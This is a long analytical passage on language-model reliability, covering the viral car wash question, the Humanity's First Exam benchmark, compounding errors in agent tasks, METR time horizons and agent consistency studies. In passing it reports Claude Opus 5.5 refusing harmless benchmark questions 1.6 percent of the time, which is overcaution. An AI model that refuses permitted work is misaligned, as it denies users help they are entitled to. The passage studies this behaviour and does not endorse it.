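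To find out how people would do, Opper worked with a company called Rapidata, which gave the question and the same two options to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5 percent chose "drive". That beats 46 of the 53 models. (Wunderlich says 48, but the listed scores give 46.)

With a sample this large, the standard error is less than half a percentage point. The quality of the sample is a bigger worry. Wunderlich describes people with "two buttons and no time to think" and mentions no check that they were paying attention. If a fifth of them pressed a button at random, about 77 percent of the others must have chosen "drive". Random pressing could explain all the wrong answers only if 57 percent of the sample did it. Inattention probably accounts for some of the errors, but hardly all of them.

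People who take more care do better on similar questions. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained raters earning $35 an hour judged everyday choices that each had an unstated requirement, like the car wash. They picked the right action 96.5 percent of the time. This figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. Still, a human baseline for such questions could be near 70 percent or above 90, depending on whether we want to measure quick answers or careful ones.

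Wunderlich also notes that GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But the two percentages measure different things, because GPT-5's comes from one model answering ten times and the human one from thousands of people answering once each. Perhaps 28.5 percent of people would say "walk" every time, or perhaps everyone would say it now and then. We would have to ask the same people again to find out.

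### Is the question unclear?

Some people blamed the question, including one quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't say where the car is, and if the car were already at the car wash, walking would make sense. Claude Opus 4.5 may have assumed this when it suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash. Questions about whether to walk or drive are also usually about distance, so a model that treats this one the same way is applying a rule that usually works but doesn't here.

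Jo's experiment indicates how much the ambiguity matters. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several conditions, with the distance changed to 100 meters. With no other instructions, the model never said "drive". When Jo added instructions stating that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, it said "drive" 6 times. The missing information therefore explains at most part of the failure, since the model still got the question wrong 14 times when it had that information.

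Jo got better results with another instruction, which told the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. The model was then right 17 times out of 20. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

When Jo also challenged the model's wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected 95 percent of those it had given without instructions. This question nearly gives the solution away, so the corrections show that the model had the information that a car has to be at the car wash, but not that it could use it unprompted. The four-part instruction isn't a reliable fix either. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given only that instruction,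 but between 0 and 30 percent of the time when the instruction was part of a longer prompt like those in commercial products.

### What one failure proves

Suppose a model that has some ability still fails a question testing it 3 percent of the time, because of lapses, and a model that lacks the ability fails 90 percent of the time. We choose a question in advance, ask it once, and the model fails. This failure is 30 times as likely (0.90/0.03) if the model lacks the ability as it is if the model has it.

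The odds that the model lacks the ability also depend on what we believed before, so they aren't necessarily 30:1. If we thought there was only a 1 percent chance that it lacked the ability, the odds rise from 1:99 to 30:99, which is a probability of about 23 percent.

If someone tries many questions and shows us only a failure, we have to compare how likely each model would be to fail at least once during the search.

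| Attempts | Fails at least once, with the ability | Fails at least once, without it | Failure favors "lacks it" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 90% | 30 to 1 |
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 78% | almost 100% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 |

After 1,000 attempts, both models would almost certainly have failed at least once, so seeing one failure doesn't help us tell them apart. The total number of failures would, because we would expect about 30 from one model and 900 from the other, but a screenshot doesn't show that total.

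Kévin's post is closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Many people try odd questions on chatbots, and the questions that go viral are the ones chatbots get wrong. Opper chose the question before testing its 53 models, so its results are much better evidence about each model. But they are weak evidence of how often models fail easy questions in general, because the question was famous for four chatbots having failed it, and models that learn from similar text tend to make similar mistakes.

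Occasional lapses can't explain the results of the 33 models that failed all ten runs. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about 6 in 10 quadrillion at a failure rate of 3 percent, compared with 35 percent at a failure rate of 90 percent. But a model might also have the ability and still fail this particular wording 95 percent of the time. Ten failures would then have a probability of 60 percent, so they fit this explanation at least as well as a missing ability. More runs with the same wording can't distinguish these two explanations, so someone has to change the question, as with the Alice problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33, and Jo's results suggest that it had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it to the original wording.

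GPT-5's seven successes and three failures are about 300 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it, but neither description fits well. A model that fails 3 percent of the time would fail exactly three times in about one of every 400 sets of ten tries. More plausibly, GPT-5 could work out the answer but failed to do so roughly 30 percent of the time.

The 3 percent is an assumption, and it is much too low for people answering this question. Presumably almost every adult knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. If so, people who have the ability failed about 28 percent of the time in Rapidata's sample, and a single wrong answer from a person favors the conclusion that they lack the ability by at most 3.5 to 1.

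### Right answers from habit

A correct answer is ambiguous too. A model might answer "drive" because it inferred that the car has to be there, or because it always recommends driving. Li and colleagues point out that we can tell the difference by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine.

They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses what a sensible person would do. They scored each model by taking the share of answers that respected the requirement when it applied and subtracting the share that respected it when it didn't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always makes the cautious choice gets 0.

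Claude Opus 4.6, which had passed all of Opper's runs, was right every time the requirement applied. But when the requirement did not apply, it made the cautious choice 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the human raters. It scored 0.82, and the raters scored 0.87. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, with a score of 0.88, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.41.

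The researchers also measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred "walk" or "drive" as the distance to the car wash increased from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. The right answer is always "drive". Six of the models preferred "walk" at short distances and switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Their preferences changed with distance much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, but with a constant shift toward driving. The purpose of the trip influenced these models, but not enough to outweigh a short distance, so it is hard to say that they either had or lacked the ability.

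The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" at every distance, although it had chosen "drive" only once in Opper's ten runs. Li and colleagues used different phrasings and measured the probabilities of the two words directly, without letting the model write a reason first. Someone who had seen only one of these tests would have confidently predicted the wrong result for the other.

### How newer models answer

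By the end of May 2026, the strongest models were getting the original question right. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll with one answer per model, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered "drive". But when Opper polled 50 models, 37 still answered "walk".

By then the question was also famous. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says that people can no longer use it to trick models because "it's been learned". Newer questions of the same kind are therefore more informative. Li and colleagues tested the versions of ten models available in July 2026. When the trip required bringing an object, the models chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for other kinds of hidden requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47 percent of the time. One question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, and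 the models answered "drive" 46 percent of the time on average.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that could not work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55 percent of the time. GPT-5.5, which had answered the car wash question correctly, passed 46 percent of the time.

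Wu and colleagues rewrote their requests until a strong model failed them and kept the ones that worked best, so these scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. In a more revealing follow-up, they took cases where a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked it about the relevant fact without the misleading task. The model could often supply the fact.

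### BrainBench and SimpleBench

Language models also miss trick questions other than the car wash one. In BrainBench, the set of 100 brainteasers that includes the rental car question, Tang found that questions with a hidden physical requirement were among the hardest. The eight models averaged 40 percent on them.

Tang also reports how often a model answered a question correctly on every run. The text describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which got the top score of 80.3 percent, was right every time on 74 of the 100 questions. If its errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, it would have been right every time on only about 52. It was wrong about three quarters of the time on the other 26 questions, so most of its failures were systematic.

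All eight models failed three of the questions every time. The models may share a blind spot, or the questions may be harder or less clear than they look. BrainBench has no human baseline, so we can't tell which is true, or whether 80.3 percent is better or worse than people would do.

SimpleBench does have a human baseline. Its creator, Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, describes one of its questions in Freethink's *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. A man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables still on it. There are none, but in 2024 leading models usually answered one or two because they focused on whether a tomato is a vegetable.

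Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a benchmark of 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. Each model answers every question five times. On the leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, GPT-4o mini scored 10.7 percent. Random guessing would score about 17 percent, so the traps in the questions drew the model toward wrong answers.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The best model scored 27 percent when Philip wrote his article in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent in November 2025. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 percent as of September 8, 2026, both above the human baseline of 83.7 percent.

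Nine people produced that baseline by answering 25 questions each. Even if we treat their 225 answers as independent, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, nearly as large as Fable 5.1's lead. The choice of people matters more. In 2024, Philip gave the questions to a handful of people who were, he admitted, more motivated and curious than average, and they averaged 92 percent. Fable 5.1 scores above the nine people but below the 2024 group. SimpleBench was once good evidence that models lacked common sense because they trailed people by more than 50 points, and that gap has gone.

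### People make simple mistakes too

Psychologists also collect questions that look easy but that most people get wrong. The best known collection is the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). In one of its three questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

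Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities. On average they got 1.24 of the three questions right, or 41 percent. A third got none right. Only 17 percent got all three right, and even at MIT fewer than half did.

People do even worse on the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. They see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Typically no more than about one person in ten gets it right, and many choose E and 4.

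But people can follow the same logic in a familiar setting. Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked students to imagine that they were police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. Each of four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old they were. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. It would have been wrong to conclude from the letters and numbers that people could not test a rule, just as it would be wrong to conclude from the car wash question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not know where a car has to be to be washed.

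These questions are famous because people get them wrong, so they too were found through a long search for failures. Nobody thinks the MIT students lack general intelligence because more than half of them missed at least one of the three questions. Someone who concludes from the car wash question that a model lacks general intelligence needs to explain why the two cases differ.

One answer is that human errors are easier to predict. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different From Human Mistakes* (2025) that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, or when they are tired or distracted. We have built safeguards around these patterns, such as having a second person check difficult work. A model can make an absurd mistake in the middle of an otherwise expert answer and sound as confident about it as about the rest.

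This is a good argument about whom to trust with a task, but a weaker one about ability. The car wash errors also weren't random. The models that said "walk" gave nearly identical reasons, and for six of the open-weight models, Li and colleagues could fit a smooth curve relating the answer to the distance. Someone who studies models can predict many of their mistakes, but most users can't, because their experience of mistakes comes from other people.

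### What people conclude from a model's mistake

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Participants learned whether one question had been answered correctly, then judged whether the next would be too. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. The judgments were consistent enough for software to predict, but they often didn't match what the models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because the larger models' good answers made people overconfident about other questions.

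In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treated an AI's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it was bad overall, and success on a task humans find hard as strong evidence that it was good. This led some of them to make poor decisions about when to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, people lost more trust in the chatbot, and used it less afterward, when the answer was further from what they would expect a person to say.

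Wunderlich generalizes in this way too, asking how models that fail the car wash question could handle business logic. The failure does predict mistakes on a narrower set of questions, those in which an object has to be at the destination. Li and colleagues gave 14 models 142 everyday questions with hidden requirements, and the models were right 84 percent of the time overall but only 62 percent on questions of this kind. Someone who asks a model for advice about errands has reason to check for that mistake.

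Opper's own results are a poor guide for business logic. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, answered correctly all ten times, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. A company that chose a model by this question would have picked Flash Lite over both.

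## Repeated trials on easy tasks in Humanity's First Exam

The car wash question tests only one small piece of common sense. To learn how reliable models are on a range of easy tasks, researchers need many questions, several attempts at each, and evidence that people find the questions easy. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026, has all three. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered each of its 544 prompts six times, without web search or code execution.

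Most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know what a model gets right every time, which they call its reliability floor.

### How the researchers chose the questions

Humanity's First Exam began with social media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes. The researchers put together 500 trial questions from these posts, other lists of failures and some simple reasoning tests. They sorted the questions into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or reversing a sequence, then wrote new questions for each skill.

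A new question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it, with each model trying it four times. The researchers then wrote four variants of each qualifying question, keeping the logic but changing the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. At least one model had to fail each variant too. This produced 315 families of five prompts.

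Four people then tried the original question in each family. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people got the question right. They dropped another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, unclear pictures or wrong answer keys. Finally, they removed one variant from each of the 136 remaining families, leaving four questions in each.

In one of these families, each picture shows words with letters in different colors. One prompt asks for the color of the second letter in every word, and the others ask about the third letters, the vowels and the second consonants.

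The audit removed almost half of the families that people had found easy. People rarely do such an audit before posting a screenshot of a model's mistake, so some viral failures are probably due to flawed questions.

### At least one right, or all of them

Let *n* be the number of attempts at a prompt, here six, and *c* the number of correct ones. We pick *k* of the *n* attempts at random. Alongside pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of them is correct, Kelly and colleagues report pass^*k*, the chance that all of them are:

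pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*.

Suppose a model gets five of six attempts right. Pass@1 is 5/6, or 83 percent. Pass@4 is 100 percent, because any four attempts must include a correct one. Pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the wrong one.

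| Correct out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model with a true five in six chance of success on each attempt would get four in a row right 48 percent of the time, well above 33 percent. But such a model will sometimes get all six attempts right and sometimes four or fewer, and the average pass^4 over all possible outcomes is the same 48 percent. The formula is therefore correct on average, but its score for any single prompt is rough.

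Kelly and colleagues score a family by multiplying the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, which gives the probability that 16 attempts, four at each prompt, are all correct. This standard is strict enough that a model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family scores only 33 percent, even though 96 percent of its answers are correct.

### Which prompts the models failed

Here are the results for some of the 18 models at the highest effort level tested.

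| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

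Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but more than 29 points behind on whole families. Part of the larger gap comes from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Opus refused to answer these harmless questions 1.6 percent of the time, which alone lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 attempts right in only about 70 percent of families (0.978^16). It actually did so in 92.4 percent, so its mistakes must cluster. Its score for getting at least one of four attempts right is barely higher than its score for getting all four right, so the mistakes cluster on particular prompts, and it solved very few prompts only some of the time. It got roughly 11 of the 544 prompts wrong on nearly every attempt and almost all the others right every time.

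The even split between inconsistent answers and consistent failures is an average over the 18 models, and individual models differ from it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was often inconsistent, getting at least one of four attempts right on 84 percent of prompts but all four right on only 53 percent. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were consistent.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the top twelve models got at least one of the 16 attempts right in 99.3 to 100 percent of families. That standard is very easy to meet, since a model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of 16 attempts right 99 percent of the time.

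The pattern within families is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. When one of the top twelve models made any mistake in a family, it usually made mistakes on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on all six attempts. Failing one prompt in a family only weakly predicted failing the rest, whereas a model that lacked the skill should have had trouble with the others too.

Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three prompts together had 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. This variant must differ from the others in a way that affects models' answers, even though the researchers checked that the logic was the same.

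A flawed question could produce the same pattern. The researchers used Claude Fable 5.2 to review the failures, and it classified only 3 percent of the wrong answers as possibly correct or defensible. But flawed questions would make up a larger share of a very good model's failures. If three of the 11 or so prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra kept failing had wrong answer keys, more than a quarter of its systematic failures would disappear.

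### Pictures and effort

Claude Fable 5.2 also sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73 percent to visual perception. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and chose the same cause in 84 percent of cases. Both judges are also among the models tested, but their agreement is unlikely to be chance.

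We would expect many of the mistakes to involve pictures, both because 58 percent of the prompts include one and because pictures were harder for the models. The nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on families with only text, and between 64 and 89 percent on families with pictures.

In about 40 percent of the failures, the model was off by one or got a single element wrong. Models repeatedly made mistakes with objects that overlapped or were partly hidden, such as keys bunched on a ring. Mistakes like these are good evidence that models see less accurately than people, but weak evidence that they reason badly. Few of the wrong answers came from models favoring familiar text.

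Extra reasoning effort helped much more with text than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family score rose from 55 to 98 percent in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67 to 70 percent in vision. Across all 18 models, extra effort raised scores by an average of 2 points for counting objects and 22 points for putting things in order. A model that has misread a picture may gain little from thinking longer.

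A little working brings most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash reliably solved 8 percent of families with no working, 37 percent at low effort and 45 percent at high effort. More working made no clear difference for Gemini 4 Neon, whose family score changed by only one point between low effort, where it used about 800 tokens per question, and the highest level, where it used nearly 10,000.

Raising GPT-6.2 Astra's effort from low to maximum removed most of its lapses but not its systematic failures. The share of prompts it answered correctly on all four attempts rose from 90.7 to 97.5 percent, while the share it answered correctly at least once stayed at 97.9 percent.

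### How reliable would people be?

On single attempts, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than the 90.8 percent that people scored on the original questions. The models also answered the variants and did about as well on them as on the originals.

The researchers had filtered the questions in people's favor, and they calculated people's score of 90.8 percent from the same answers they had used to choose the questions. A new group of people would therefore probably score a little lower. On all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3 percent. A reviewer attributed 244 of their 248 mistakes to the people themselves and four to the questions.

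People and models also had different weaknesses. People did worst on mathematics and symbols (76 percent) and best on vision (84 percent), while models scored 98 percent on mathematics and 83 percent on vision. Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the skills that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. For example, people had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

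This correlation may be partly due to the researchers needing questions that would make a model fail. In logic, where models are strong, they would have had to write fairly tricky questions, which people get wrong too. In vision, an ordinary photograph of overlapping keys might be enough. The correlation is therefore a poor estimate of the one we would find with everyday questions. It does fit the idea of jaggedness, because ranking tasks by how hard people find them would not have predicted where these models failed.

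Kelly and colleagues have no human figure to compare with the models' family scores, because each person answered a question only once and nobody answered the variants. Repeating a question six times would not work well with people, because they would remember their previous answer, whereas a model has no memory of earlier rollouts. Researchers could instead spread the attempts over several months, or give people many close variants of each question.

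We can still estimate a rough range for the human score. Getting all 16 attempts right requires getting the original question right on the first try, which people did 90.8 percent of the time, so their family score could not be higher than that. If their mistakes were independent, it would be about 21 percent (0.908^16). GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 percent is just above the top of this range. The margin of error is several points, but people would surely make at least occasional mistakes in the other 15 attempts, so Astra is probably at least as reliable on these questions as one person working alone without tools. All but one of the other models fall inside the range, so we can't tell whether they are more or less reliable than a person.

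### What the selection of prompts rules out

Every prompt is in the exam because some model failed it, so we can't use the scores, or the questions that go viral, to estimate how often models fail ordinary easy questions. If models failed only one easy question in a thousand, researchers who tried 100,000 would still find about a hundred failures to build a benchmark from.

The selection also makes progress hard to measure. GPT-5.5 had a family score of 52 percent, but it was one of the models the researchers used to find difficult questions, so its score is lower than it would be on questions chosen without it. Claude Fable 5.1, at 50 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 74 percent, can be compared more fairly because the researchers used neither to choose the questions.

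Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. Their failures show that weaknesses partly carry over from one generation of models to the next, and that even the best model of November 2026 failed systematically on questions that most people can answer in a minute or two.

### How small errors add up

Even a 2 percent error rate can matter in a long task, because there are many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, the probability of finishing *n* steps is *p*^*n*.

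| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Improving per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would add less than a point to a benchmark score, but it would let a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how many steps models can carry out and found that larger models could continue for more turns.

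The same calculation gives unrealistic results for people, however. Someone who was right 90.8 percent of the time at each step would have less than an even chance of getting through eight steps, and almost no chance of finishing a long task. People do finish long tasks, so at least one of the calculation's assumptions must be wrong for them, and it may be wrong for models too.

Not every step can ruin a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. A mistake in most of the other 96 might have wasted only a little time.

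Agents can also correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 2.2 percent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten. The rate of uncorrected mistakes is then 0.22 percent per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 11 to 80 percent. Corrections take extra steps, so a long run can be a sign of trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of a task that needs 20 operations but takes 80 because of repeated failures. Applying the simple formula to all 80 would count the repairs as extra chances to fail.

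### When a model can notice its mistakes

Correction helps more when a model gets clear feedback, such as a program crashing. Without such feedback, models are not very good at correcting themselves, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. It cites a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 27 percent of its own errors and the strongest corrected 17 percent. The strongest model made far fewer errors, and those may have been harder to spot.

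A model that miscounts the same mugs on all six attempts is failing systematically and will probably miscount them again when it checks. The voting that Meyerson and colleagues used to solve a million-move Tower of Hanoi would not help either, because it works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Repetition can remove lapses, but correcting a systematic failure requires a different method, a tool or another person.

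An unnoticed mistake can also do more damage than the simple formula assumes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how agents reuse an early error, such as a missing filter in a database search, as if it were correct. The later steps may then all be consistent with each other even though the result is wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* identifies another problem, self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the text it is working from contains its earlier ones.

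The formula therefore underestimates success in work with good feedback, such as programming, and can overestimate it in work where nobody notices an early error.

### Tasks that take people 27 hours

If small errors always added up in the simple way, models could not do long tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can complete, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

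*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

A typical question in *Humanity's First Exam* takes a person about a minute. If a model had a 2.2 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time, it would have an even chance of failing within about half an hour. On METR's tasks, the best models last around 50 times as long. Some of the difference comes from the questions. Kelly and colleagues chose theirs to make models fail, and most of the failures involved pictures, while METR's tasks are mostly about code. Programmers and models can also run code to see whether it works. The original METR paper attributes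 the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks at its horizon, which take people 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures clustered on particular tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on particular prompts. Someone who knew which tasks were which could rely on GPT-5 for the third it always completed and avoid wasting money on retrying the third it always failed.

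Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. If mistakes came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of about nine hours at 80 percent and 23 minutes at 99 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because mistakes cluster. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

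The 27 hours are not very precise either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the rate at which horizons double. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve and found that multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were not much harder for models than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily.

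A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The people who did them for comparison were new to the work, so they were slower than someone who already knew the project. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

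### Agents that repeat the same task

METR's horizons are based on how often a model succeeds, but someone who depends on an agent also needs to know whether it will succeed again on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer service representative who can change bookings and issue refunds. The models dated from early 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) to mid-2026.

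The researchers measured how consistent the agents were, how well they coped with altered conditions, and how well they predicted their own success. Over 24 months of releases, the combined score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The combined score showed moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

This seems to conflict with the rapid growth of METR's time horizons, but part of the explanation is how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails therefore scores 1. If a new model solves a task four times out of five where the old one never did, consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model. The researchers wanted a measure that didn't depend on accuracy, and this one does show whether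 an agent's behavior is repeatable, but not how often we can rely on the agent to be right, which pass^*k* measures.

Some of the other findings don't depend on this definition. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or returned data in a different format. But rewording the instructions could still lower their success rate, whereas a human employee would hardly notice the difference between "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

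Newer models also estimated their overall success rates more accurately, but they were not always better at identifying which of their attempts had failed. They had generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models had become worse. If an agent can estimate that a tenth of its results are wrong but can't identify which ones, its user doesn't know which results to check.

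Rabanser and colleagues tested only two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When they included the faulty tasks, the models appeared less accurate and more overconfident, since an agent that confidently gave the right answer lost points if the answer key was wrong.

An error rate can matter much more when no one checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended. A programmer can read a suggested change before accepting it. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and an agent working alone would have moved the money before anyone could check.

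## Two measures of generality, the ten-domain AGI score and ARC-AGI-3

An agent's error rate on airline bookings is a poor measure of how well it reads, remembers or sees. Measuring general capability requires deciding which abilities count and how to combine the results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes these decisions explicit. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the breadth and strength of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, and it scores models on a scale where 100 percent means AGI. Gary Marcus, who used the Tower of Hanoi results to argue against language models, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

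### The ten domains

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and finding which results correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each.

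| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
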